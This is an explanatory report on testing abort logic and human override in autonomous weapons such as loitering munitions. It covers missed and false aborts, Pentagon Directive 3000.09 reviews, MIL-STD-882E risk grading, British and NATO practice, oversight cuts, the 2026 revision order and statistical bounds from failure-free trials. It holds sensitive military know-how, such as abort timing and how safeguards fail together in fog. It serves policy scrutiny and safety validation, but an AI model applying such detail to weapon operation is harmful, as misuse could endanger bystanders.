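# Validation and error bounds for abort logic and human override in autonomous weapons

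## How an attack is continued, aborted or overridden

An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This definition closely follows the one in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which most writers cite as Directive 3000.09. According to the World Economic Forum's *Autonomous weapons are already here* (2017), autonomous weapons in 2017 were mostly defensive systems that worked under human supervision and fired by themselves when people had too little time to respond. The only offensive type then known was the loitering munition, which *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) defines as an expendable uncrewed aircraft that can hover over an area, detect targets with its sensors and crash into them.

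After activation, three safeguards can still prevent a wrong strike. The detection threshold is the score above which the weapon's detector treats an object as a target. The abort logic is the set of onboard rules that break off an attack when the conditions for continuing are not met. An override is a person's command that stops or changes what the weapon is doing. A weapon is operator-supervised if its design lets a person intervene and stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. How much to trust these safeguards depends on how often they fail, and counting failures requires knowing what each safeguard can do at a given moment.

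### From search to strike

In a hypothetical case, a unit launches a camera-guided loitering munition to look for armoured vehicles inside a marked area for up to an hour. The munition attacks on its own, but an operator watching its video can stop it.

By the time the search begins, people have already exercised most of their control. They chose the area, the time limit and the types of target before launch, and Bode and Watts stress that they often did so without knowing when or where an attack would happen. While the detector scans the ground, the abort logic has no attack to break off yet, and the operator can still send the aircraft elsewhere with almost no downside.

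The software first detects a possible target by marking part of the picture for a closer look, such as a warm shape the size of a vehicle. It then classifies the shape by assigning it to a category and giving it a score. In many detectors, one program does both at once. If the score for "armoured vehicle" exceeds the threshold, the weapon treats the object as a target. If the object is really a tractor, the detector has accepted a non-target as a target, which is called a false alarm. The World Economic Forum notes that clutter and bad weather quickly degrade automatic target recognition. At this stage no attack has begun, and the operator can still reject the object.

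At commitment, the munition selects one object, locks its tracker onto it and turns towards it. The abort logic has an attack to stop only from this point on. It checks its conditions many times a second, while the operator sees the object marked on a screen and has to decide whether to intervene.

During the final approach, the operator's view improves as the time left to stop the attack runs out. The operator may see only from close up that the "tank" is a tractor, or that people are standing beside a real tank. Suppose the munition flies at 50 metres a second, towards the slow end of the range in *Loitering Munitions (Explosive UAVs)*, an overview from the Israeli security institute INSS. A dive from 1,500 metres then lasts 30 seconds. If the munition needs 100 metres to pull out, the abort deadline, the latest moment at which an abort or override can still prevent the strike, falls two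 seconds before impact. If a command takes another second to arrive and take effect, the operator must send it at least three seconds before impact. Experiments are needed to show whether people can decide that fast.

Real weapons distribute control over these stages in different ways. Bode and Watts count four points of control for the operator of Harop, a camera-guided munition from Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI). The operator sets the loitering area, can redirect the aircraft in flight, inspects the target on video before authorising an attack, and can abort the attack afterwards. When several Harops are in the air, the operator picks one for search and attack and only monitors the others, according to The Aviationist's *Let’s Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions* (2022), which was written with IAI's help.

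### Grounds for aborting, and what the weapon does next

Abort logic acts on measurements, which can be wrong even when the rule that uses them works perfectly. The usual grounds for aborting an attack differ considerably in how prone their measurements are to error.

| Ground for aborting | What the weapon registers | Where this can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Target lost | The tracker or seeker no longer finds the object | The tracker may slide onto a neighbouring object and report no loss |
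| Confidence fallen | The classification score drops below a set value | A wrong classification can keep a high score |
| Boundary crossed | The estimated position lies outside the stored area | The position estimate may be off |
| Time expired | The clock passes the limit | The clock is reliable but carries no information about the scene |
| Link lost | No valid message arrives for a set interval | Messages may still arrive, but too late to matter |
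| Person seen nearby | The detector or the operator notices someone near the target | People indoors or under trees do not show |

The boundary and time rules need only a navigation system and a clock. Three of the others (target, confidence, bystanders) depend on the same camera that was used to pick the target. Fog can make the detector mistake a tractor for a tank, hide the farmer next to it from the abort logic, and give the operator the same unclear image. This is a common-cause failure, in which one condition makes several safeguards fail together. It is the main reason three safeguards may protect much less well than three independent ones would.

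IAI's Harpy, an older munition that targets radars, has about the simplest abort logic on public record. It flies to its loitering area, compares the signals it receives with a stored library of air-defence radars, and dives on a radar that matches. If the radar stops transmitting, Harpy can break off the attack automatically and, Bode and Watts report, re-enter its loitering pattern. The abort rule depends only on the radar's signal, and Harpy's seeker cannot detect a person standing beside the antenna because it receives only radio emissions.

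If the Storm Shadow cruise missile cannot identify its target and the risk of collateral damage is high, it flies to a crash point that planners chose beforehand, according to AIN's *Combat Debut for Typhoon/Storm Shadow Pairing* (2021). Nobody can change the missile's targeting in flight, so this onboard rule has to do much of what Harop's designers leave to an operator.

Other weapons climb away and try again. AeroVironment, the American maker of the Switchblade 600, advertises a "wave-off" for when non-combatants appear near the target. ASDNews' *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems* (2020) reports that the operator can then attack the same target later, or a different one. The company says the operator can cancel "within seconds of impact", according to Defense Advancement's *AeroVironment Unveils New Loitering Missile System*. This is the manufacturer's description,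 and trials would be needed to establish a success rate.

A small quadcopter such as IAI's Rotem can fly back to its operator, but Harop has no landing gear. After an aborted attack, the operator can use the same Harop against other targets for the rest of its nine hours in the air, The Aviationist reports. If *pin point accuracy*, an article in the Indian defence magazine FORCE, is right, Harop destroys itself when the whole mission ends without a strike.

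All of these fallbacks carry risk. A crash point is safe only if it is still empty when the missile gets there. A munition that returns to its search passes over the same ground with the same detector, which may repeat its mistake, so the munition may still attack in error later in the flight, even after a successful abort.

### Approval and veto

Makers advertise most loitering munitions on the market as needing an operator's approval before they attack, though the weapons may search and track by themselves. The Pentagon calls this arrangement semi-autonomous, and much of the literature describes the human as "in the loop". The hypothetical munition above instead has a veto design, in which the weapon attacks unless someone stops it and the human is "on the loop".

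If the operator does nothing for half a minute because another aircraft needs attention, an approval weapon keeps circling, but a veto weapon dives because the operator's silence counts as consent. A broken link produces the same silence. Before commitment, it leaves the approval weapon harmless because no authorisation can reach it, but the veto weapon can still attack and can no longer be stopped from outside. Designers can fix this by making the weapon abort when it loses its link, but they have a motive not to, because the ability to work without a link is one of the attractions of autonomy.

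The contrast is less clear once an attack has begun. The early Switchblade combined approval with a later veto. The operator confirmed the target on live video and sent a command that armed the munition and locked it onto its course, but could still call off the strike afterwards (Shephard Media, *AeroVironment wins $4.9m US Army contract*). Earlier versions of the larger Switchblade 600 could continue pursuing a selected target after losing the data link, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). Once an attack was approved, then, this weapon too could continue without further input from the operator. Knowing that a human approves every attack is therefore not enough to establish what happens if the scene changes ten seconds later.

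The hardware also doesn't determine which design a weapon has. IAI offers a munition with two seekers, one for radar signals and one for images, and lists human-in-the-loop and fully autonomous operation as options. The Aviationist identifies it as the Mini Harpy and explains that it can choose radars by itself but needs an operator when it uses the camera. In both cases, the operator can abort at any stage. Just Security reports that Anduril, an American company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but that its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each attack. Bode and Watts could not establish from public sources whether and when crews use the autonomous mode of Harpy and Harop. These differences matter for testing because trials of a weapon in approval mode show how well people authorise attacks but are poor evidence of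 how well the same people would stop them.

### Kinds of error

An abort demand is a situation in which the abort logic or the operator should stop the attack. If the attack continues anyway, that is a missed abort. A false abort is an attack that stopped when it should have continued.

Missed aborts have to be counted per abort demand, meaning per attack that should be aborted, because counting them per attack can make a bad safeguard look good. Suppose a weapon starts 1,000 attacks, 20 of which should be aborted, and 2 of those 20 go ahead. The error rate per abort demand is 10%, which measures how well the safeguard works. The rate per attack is only 0.2%, mostly because so few attacks needed to be aborted.

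The two errors pull against each other. Let *c* be the weapon's confidence, during the approach, that the attack is still proper, and let the abort logic break off whenever *c* falls below a set value *a*. Then:

- missed-abort rate = P(*c* ≥ *a*, given that the attack should stop)
- false-abort rate = P(*c* < *a*, given that the attack should continue)

Raising *a* never increases the rate of missed aborts and never reduces the rate of false ones. As an invented example, take 100 attacks that should stop and 100 that should continue. Setting *a* to 0.6 might give 12 missed aborts and 5 false ones, while 0.8 might give 3 missed and 20 false. Timing rules involve a similar trade-off. If the confidence must stay low for a full second before the weapon reacts, brief flickers in the image cause fewer false aborts, but some justified aborts come after the deadline. Only better information, such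 as from a sharper sensor or a second angle of view, reduces both errors together, because it more clearly separates attacks that should continue from those that should stop.

The Department of Defense defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives. A missed-abort rate is therefore of little use without the false-abort rate at the same setting, since a weapon that always aborted would never miss an abort but would also never complete an attack. When the link to the operator breaks, a weapon that needs human approval tends to lose attacks that should have gone ahead, while a weapon that attacks unless vetoed tends to complete attacks that someone would have stopped.

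The error that matters most in the end is the unintended engagement, force used against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The directive also includes unacceptable collateral damage, so a correctly identified tank with a family sheltering behind it can lead to one. A false alarm leads to one only if the later safeguards fail as well:

P(strike, given a false alarm) = P(abort logic misses it) × P(operator fails to stop it, given that the abort logic missed it)

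If the abort logic misses one false alarm in ten, and the operator misses one in ten of those, one false alarm in a hundred ends in a strike. It is easy to overlook that the operator's rate here covers only errors the abort logic has already missed. An operator who catches nine errors in ten on a clear day may catch far fewer of these, because they tend to occur in fog.

### Verification, validation and certification

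Directive 3000.09 requires "rigorous" verification and validation, but its glossary only spells out the abbreviation V&V and defines neither word. Engineers usually use verification to mean checking whether a system meets its specification, and validation to mean checking whether it does what its users need in the conditions of use.

A weapon can pass verification and fail validation. Suppose a specification requires the munition to begin breaking off within half a second of its detector reporting a person within 100 metres of the target. Engineers feed the software thousands of such reports, and it reacts in time to every one, so it passes verification. Then they fly the munition over a village, where the detector misses people in the shade of trees. The abort logic receives no report, and the attack continues. The software met its specification, but the weapon failed validation because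 it did not break off when people were near the target. Validation also depends on the amount of testing, because the error rate could still be quite high after a handful of flights without failures.

Certification is an authority's decision that the existing evidence is good enough. It applies to a particular version of the weapon and to stated operating conditions, meaning the terrain, weather, targets, bystanders, communications and enemy action for which the testers have results. If the software or the theatre of war changes, the authority must decide again.

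Evidence for such a decision can come from official requirements, the statistics of repeated trials, detector tests with recorded data, and checks of the abort logic through analysis, simulation and induced faults. It can also come from experiments with operators, live trials and records of operational use.

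## What authorities require before and after fielding

Certification starts with a list of what the evidence must cover. The fullest public list for autonomous weapons is probably Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, lethal or not, but not to mines, unarmed drones, cyber weapons or munitions that an operator steers by hand. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out that it does not require manual control over them either. People can exercise the required judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. They may make all these decisions before launch, so the rules for stopping an attack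 matter a great deal.

### The duty to stop

The directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a period, an area and other limits that match what its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. In effect, this makes some form of abort logic compulsory in American autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

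The munition that hunts armoured vehicles would have to break off or request operator input when it reaches the edge of its area or its hour runs out. If the link is down, it cannot request input, so it has to break off. But the Department of Defense does not include a working link among the limits it names. A veto weapon that loses contact inside its area, with time left, may apparently continue its attack unless the commander has made the link one of the "operational constraints". The clause does not mention bystanders either. Whether the weapon must break off or request input when a person walks up to the target depends on what the commander intended and on whether anyone built that intention into the software. The clause also sets no maximum reaction time or minimum success rate.

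For the override, the directive requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Its definition of an operator-supervised weapon also requires that operators be able to terminate engagements, "including in the event of a weapon system failure". Read strictly, this excludes an override that works only while the weapon's computer is working. If the abort command runs through the same processor as the detector, one crash can disable both. To show that a weapon meets the definition, testers would have to make parts of it fail and then try to stop it.

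### Tests against an enemy who adapts

The directive requires developmental testing, in which engineers check whether the design works while they can still change it, and operational testing, in which troops use the weapon under conditions close to combat. Together with verification and validation, these tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon functions as anticipated "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Testers must also look for unanticipated emergent behaviour and repeat their cyber tests as the design develops.

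The Department of Defense's list of failures includes human error, coding errors, poor communications, jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations. A munition that dives on a decoy placed beside a house has therefore failed, even if every component worked to specification, and its maker cannot dismiss the result as the enemy's doing. But an adaptive enemy changes its methods after the trials. The trials cover only the countermeasures that testers thought of at the time, so a high score is weak evidence of how the weapon will perform against later ones.

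For weapons that use AI, the directive requires testers to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms on new input data. This is sensible, because an army that finds its detector mistaking ambulances for trucks will want a correction within days. But each correction produces software that the earlier trials did not test, so faster repairs make the original evidence less applicable to the weapon in use.

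### Two reviews, and the weapons that skip them

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, which begins around the time engineers have settled on a preliminary design. They are the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A second review takes place before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. The officials must verify different things at each review.

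| Matter | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows for it | Demonstrations show that controls, doctrine and training allow for it |
| Limits on time and area | The design keeps the weapon within them, or makes it stop or ask | No separate item |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and the plan for its use account for it | No separate item, apart from the law of war and the rules of engagement |
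| Reliability | Test plans exist, to a standard that fits the possible harm | Tests assess it under realistic conditions, including enemy action |
| Correction of faults | No separate item | Tests have demonstrated fast reprogramming |
| Monitoring | No separate item | A monitoring regime is in place |
| Legality | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

The development review requires that the weapon be designed to stop, but the fielding list does not expressly require a demonstration that it does. The directive's general policy still applies, and a careful reviewer would ask whether the weapon stops. But the only technical result that the list expressly requires to be demonstrated is fast reprogramming. For reliability, it requires that tests "assess" it. A test that found a 10% missed-abort rate would satisfy that item as written, and officials would then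 have to decide whether 10% was good enough.

Several classes of weapon are exempt from both reviews. One is semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode, which includes most approval-type loitering munitions. Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous depends on what the operator selected. A weapon sent against a particular formation of enemy tanks is semi-autonomous, because the formation is a specific target group. A munition set to attack any tank of a given model within ten kilometres needs both reviews, because a model is only a type of target and the munition selects which tanks to attack.

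Operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed platforms, or installations with people in them, against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt, provided that they select only materiel targets, meaning equipment rather than people. The Department of Defense extends the exemption to operator-supervised defence of remotely piloted and autonomous vehicles, and to weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. There is a reasonable case for this, since a ship's crew facing incoming missiles has no time to approve each shot, navies have used such defences for decades, and a missile has nobody aboard. However, crewed aircraft also count as equipment. Officials who grant the exemption also assume that the operator can intervene, which is the safeguard that most needs checking because sudden, massed attacks leave the operator the least time to act.

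The duties to test and to terminate also apply to exempt weapons, and programme staff must document why a weapon qualifies for exemption before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the two senior reviews for "urgent military need", but the waiver clause does not cover the testing section or the duty to terminate. A weapon with a waiver must therefore meet every technical requirement that a reviewed weapon meets, although the waiver removes the officials who would have asked for proof.

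### The missing number

The directive does not state a permissible rate of unintended engagements, missed aborts or failed overrides. It gives no percentage or number of trials for "sufficient confidence", so the phrase does not refer to statistical confidence. It also gives no figure for the "acceptable levels" to which the military must reduce unintended engagements, and its definition of failure expressly does not require the lowest possible risk. It does not specify who decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, or by what measure.

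The document makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing "the establishment of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for the performance of autonomy". It lists this task among research priorities, alongside the development of new test methods, and sets no deadline or requirement to publish. The same official oversees standards and metrics for developmental testing, with particular attention to unintended engagements, and "concrete, testable requirements" for all the non-AI parts of a weapon. Those requirements cover the timer and the boundary check but not a learned detector. For AI, the corresponding task is to draft testable requirements for implementing the department's ethical principles, which is much vaguer than setting a limit on false alarms.

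No threshold under this clause appears to have been published in the almost four years since. Individual programmes may well have classified ones, because a contractor needs some figure to design to. A single figure for all weapons would also make little sense, because a ship's last-ditch missile defence and a munition that searches farmland for an hour expose different people to different risks. The American government made a similar argument about human judgement in a 2018 paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, calling "appropriate" a flexible term with no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level". The directive could let the value vary and still require every programme to state one before it starts testing, per abort demand and with an upper confidence bound, but it contains no such rule.

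### How MIL-STD-882E grades risk

The directive brings in numbers through MIL-STD-882E (2012), the safety standard it cites for hardware and software. Under this standard, engineers list a system's hazards and rate each one by how severe the resulting accident would be and how likely it is.

The severity grades run from catastrophic to negligible. An accident is catastrophic if it could kill or permanently and totally disable someone, or cost $10 million or more. Critical accidents could cause permanent partial disability or put at least three people in hospital, marginal ones could make someone miss a day or more of work, and anything less is negligible. For probability, the standard defines levels in words and gives example figures in an appendix, which a programme may adopt or replace. Severity and probability together determine the level of risk.

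| Probability level | Example range | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Below 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

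The standard uses the level of risk in the table to determine which official must sign, but it does not prohibit any level. A high risk goes to a more senior official than a medium one, and that official decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The risk grade also depends on what the engineers count. Suppose that a munition misses 2% of its abort demands, that one attack in fifty produces an abort demand, and that each missed abort could kill a bystander. The probability of a missed abort is 1 in 50 per abort demand, which is "probable" and makes the risk high, but 1 in 2,500 per attack, which is "remote" and makes the risk serious. MIL-STD-882E calls for engineers to state the unit of exposure but lets them choose it, so a reader who sees only "remote" cannot tell which unit they used. The severity scale is also coarse at the top, since one death and fifty deaths both count as catastrophic.

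For software, the standard largely avoids probabilities, on the grounds that the chance of a single software function failing is hard to determine and cannot be based on past data. Engineers instead combine the severity of the hazard with the degree of control that the software has over it. Software that could cause a catastrophic accident, with nothing independent able to step in, receives the highest criticality index. The programme must then analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth for safety. Adding an independent safeguard that has time to intervene lowers the control category, but for catastrophic hazards the required effort stays the same.

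This regime is demanding, and it suits ordinary abort logic, a few hundred or thousand lines of code that compare a position with a boundary, much better than it suits a neural network, whose behaviour depends on millions of learned values. An engineer can find no fault in the code that runs the network even though the network misclassifies a tractor as a tank. The procedure produces a record of the work done, from which nobody can calculate how often the abort will fail.

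### Guidance for AI, and practice in Britain and NATO

Two newer American documents deal with AI directly. In December 2024, the Pentagon's operational test office issued DoD Manual 5000.101, on operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. In February 2025, its research and engineering office published a guidebook on developmental testing of AI-enabled systems. Their main addition to the older rules is testing the data itself. A detector's results mean little if the test images resemble the training images more than they resemble the battlefield, so testers need to know where both sets came from. The guidance also calls for testing the model, the complete system and the people working with it, because a weapon with a good detector can still perform badly if its operators trust it too much. Testing is meant to continue for as long as the system is in use. The guidance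 leaves the required error rates to each programme because it covers all sorts of military AI.

Britain's nearest equivalent is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It turns the ministry's ethical principles for AI, including reliability, into duties for project teams, makes named senior officers answerable for those duties, and requires higher-level approval for riskier projects. Like the American directive, it sets responsibilities and procedures but no numerical limit on errors.

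British safety practice differs more in its underlying test. A project team has to produce a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. The team must also show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, which means reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. The American wording lets a team stop once the risk is acceptable, whereas the British test would still require a second sensor for the abort logic if the sensor were cheap and helped. This is the better rule for a field without agreed thresholds, because it requires designers to keep reducing risk even before anyone has settled on a number. But British safety law developed to address harm to workers and the public at home, and it is much less clear how far its test protects a farmer beside an enemy tank.

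NATO does not certify its members' weapons, so each government makes that decision itself. The alliance provides common safety standards for munitions and their software, and in 2021 it adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI. One of them, governability, calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour, much like the Pentagon's principle of the same name. NATO's revised AI strategy of 2024 aims for shared testing arrangements across the alliance. An ally that buys an American munition would still have to rely on American trials for a missed-abort rate or run its own.

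### After fielding

The directive requires every change after initial operational testing, including software changes, to go through "appropriate" verification, validation and testing to confirm that it has not degraded critical safety features. Testers should use automated tools, such as simulation, whenever feasible.

They must also identify any new operating states. An operating state describes what the system is doing at a given moment. A munition might be searching, tracking, committed to an attack or breaking one off. The state transition matrix is a table showing which states can follow which. Suppose an update lets the munition go straight from breaking off to committed, so that it can resume an attack once a bystander has left. The update adds no new states, but it adds a transition that changes the abort logic. The Department of Defense says changes to the matrix "may" require follow-on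 operational testing of the whole system, as the operational test office directs. The Congressional Research Service describes the duty more strictly, as if any change to the operating state, including one due to machine learning, sent the system back through testing, but the department's text leaves more to the test office's discretion.

This scheme has a weakness when a detector is retrained. New training data can change the false-alarm rate considerably without changing any state or any path between states. Only the general clause about "appropriate" testing then applies, and the directive gives no statistical method for working out how many new trials would be appropriate.

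The senior officials must review the weapon again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those they approved. The wording does not address accumulated changes. Twenty small updates, none of them substantial, could produce a weapon quite unlike the approved one.

Before fielding, the officials must verify that somebody will monitor for changes in the operating environment, the data the system receives and how troops use it. Commanders must use the weapon in line with its design, testing and certification. A munition that passed its trials over desert should therefore not go to a forested front before someone asks whether the results still hold.

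NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey of officials on ten military AI projects by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. Officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously after deployment. The sample is tiny, some projects were at an early stage, and they included surveillance and planning tools as well as weapons. GAO assessed the projects against a 2021 memo on responsible AI, which is guidance, rather than against Directive 3000.09. Even so, an official who does not know whether a project will be monitored has probably not budgeted for monitoring. The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026.

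### Who sees the evidence

The defence secretary must report any change to the directive to Congress's defence committees within 30 days. Until the end of 2029, a yearly report must also list the autonomous weapons that officials have approved, with dates, as well as any waivers and the reviews still under way, according to DefenseScoop (2024). The defence act for fiscal 2026 also requires the secretary to notify the committees of each waiver within 30 days of issuing it. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, an entry in an archive of AI laws, the notice must include the rationale, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. It does not have to include test results, so a committee could learn that the Pentagon had fielded a munition without senior review but not how often its abort logic worked in trials.

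The public sees less, because both the waiver notices and the yearly reports may carry a classified annex, as AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066* notes for the reports. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons. Secrecy about a weapon's failure modes is justified, since an enemy could exploit them, but it also keeps outsiders from seeing which weapons passed, on what evidence, or what the reviewers meant by "acceptable" in a real case.

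So much depends on the people inside who check programmes independently, and there are now fewer of them. In May 2025 the defence secretary ordered the operational test office to cut staff and any function that the law did not require. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 authorised civilian posts that month, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. Posts covering land warfare went from 19 to 4 and then to 5. The office's oversight list also shrank, for several reasons, from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Even so, there were nearly four programmes per authorised civilian post in January 2026, compared with three before the cuts.

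Staff told the auditors that they now handled more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They saw a greater risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented operational shortfalls. GAO reports that they also lost normal access to test data for about two months when work under a support contract stopped. Their colleagues' recent job losses may have influenced their views, and the auditors did not look at autonomous weapons separately. The staffing figures, however, do not depend on those views. The reorganisation streamlined some processes but did not make up for the lost capacity.

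The cuts matter more for autonomous weapons than for most other weapons because, under the directive, data collection after initial testing, extra tests of new operating states and follow-on tests of the whole system all happen "as directed by" this office. If the office lacks the people to issue directions, those provisions will have little effect.

The middle tier of acquisition, a shortened route for getting new equipment to troops within a few years, adds to the problem. In February 2026 the office's list included 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier efforts, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), although Congress had provided $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to widen that coverage. Staff worried that the services might choose this route to avoid some operational tests. The directive's testing requirements apply to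 every route, with or without the office's oversight, but for most middle-tier weapons the service that wants the weapon would be the main judge of whether those requirements had been met.

### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives the national security agencies two competing aims. They must adopt AI faster by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and they must ensure that it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, with rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification.

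The memorandum's definitions give some idea of what a new directive might contain. Robustness means keeping up a level of performance under varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". This goes further in one respect than the 2023 directive, which concentrates on realistic environments and foreseeable enemy action, because testers would have to fly the munition in weather and terrain it was not designed for. Controllability means being able to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". The 2023 directive is stricter here because the operator has to be able to end the engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, whereas a correction can come after the strike. The memorandum sets no error rates, but it orders standardised test methods for national security AI within 120 days, for publication "where appropriate".

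A week later Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the haste would affect safeguards. Gallego (2026) feared an update that would speed up fielding, compress testing or curtail human judgement. He asked six questions, with answers due by 26 June, about protection against friendly fire, harm to civilians in host countries, manipulation by adversaries who want to provoke an incident, the briefing of allies, and whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group has its own staff for preventing civilian harm. Manipulation matters for validation because an enemy who gains politically from a wrong strike will look for the conditions in which the safeguards fail, so an average error rate over ordinary conditions understates the risk. Gallego did not ask for an error rate or a number of trials in any of the six questions.

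NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that Gallego had received no answer about a week after sending the letter, though the deadline had not yet passed. A defence official told the outlet that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. That is hard to reconcile with a directive that sets out how to get autonomous weapons approved. If the official meant that people always decide to launch, the statement is defensible, but it gives no assurance that anyone can stop the attack. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version of the directive as a Pentagon official, was less worried than Gallego and told NOTUS that he trusted the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. Commanders have a strong interest in weapons that hit what they are aimed at, but a weaker interest in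 a low missed-abort rate, because the harm from a missed abort falls largely on other people and a cautious setting makes commanders forgo some attacks.

The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. Just Security still described the update as pending on 24 July, and no new text appears to have become public since, so the 2023 testing and termination clauses are the only ones available to examine. The most important questions for error bounds are whether a new version would still require the weapon to end the engagement or seek operator input when it cannot keep within its limits, whether the testing duties would still apply regardless of the procurement route, and whether the "minimum thresholds" would be given values or a deadline.

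The 2023 directive's scope may also change. It applies only to weapon systems, so a program that only recommends targets can fall outside its testing rules. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets is a weapon system in its own right, even when a separate drone delivers the explosive. If an operator accepts a wrong recommendation, the munition receives the wrong target as the intended one, and an abort rule that checks for departures from the operator's intention will not catch the error.

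Congress may write some of this into law, so that a later directive could not undo it. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 that would put the review process into statute, with testing requirements and a central repository for incident reports, according to Breaking Defense (2026). A draft from the House Armed Services Committee included a programme to report, track and analyse AI incidents. The incident records would probably improve error bounds the most. Trials can estimate how often a safeguard fails under the conditions that testers chose, but finding out whether those were the right conditions requires counting failures in service.

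## What a given number of trials can prove

Statistical methods can turn a test record into an upper limit on the error rate, but they cannot determine how much confidence is "sufficient" for Directive 3000.09. A few dozen flights are too few to demonstrate a low missed-abort rate.

### Trials without a failure

Suppose testers confront a munition with *n* abort demands and it breaks off every time. Its true missed-abort rate *p* may still be well above zero, since a munition that misses one demand in fifty has an 82% chance of handling ten in a row correctly. If the trials are independent and *p* stays the same throughout, the probability of a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of *p* at which that probability has fallen to 5%:

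(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, and so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the bound is roughly 3/*n*. Safety engineers use the same rule for automated cars. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 requires a car to drive a distance of −ln(α) divided by the permitted rate of hazardous events, without causing such an event. Here α is the accepted chance of passing a car that is too dangerous. When α is 5%, the numerator is again about 3.

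| Abort demands, all handled correctly | 95% upper bound on the missed-abort rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| About 3 million | One in a million |

Ten flawless trials are compatible with a miss rate of one abort in four. Even a munition with a miss rate at the 1% bound has a 63% chance of missing at least one of its next hundred abort demands.

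The "95%" describes the test, not the munition itself. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that if the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of a clean record would be at most 5%. If a firm submitted only bad munitions, a few would pass, all of them bad. Repeated attempts weaken the guarantee further, because a team that explains away each failure and restarts the count will eventually get a bad munition through. With a true failure rate of 1%, ten attempts at 299 clean trials have a 40% chance of producing at least one pass.

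### Trials with failures

A rule that tolerates no failures can also reject good weapons. If the requirement is a failure rate below 1% and the munition's true rate is 0.1%, it still has about a one-in-four chance of failing at least one of 299 trials. Testers can reduce that risk by allowing one or two failures in a longer series, provided they fix the number of trials and the number of allowed failures beforehand.

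| Failures allowed | Trials needed for a 1% bound | Chance that a munition with a true rate of 0.1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |

For any other count, testers can use the exact binomial bound, which statisticians call the Clopper-Pearson bound. After *k* failures in *n* trials, it is the value of *p* that satisfies

Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*) = 0.05, summed over *i* = 0 to *k*

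C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to pick *i* trials out of *n*, so the left side is the probability of seeing *k* failures or fewer. With *k* = 0 the formula reduces to the earlier one. "Exact" means the method gives a bound above the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever the true rate is. Because failures come in whole numbers, the bound is usually slightly higher than necessary.

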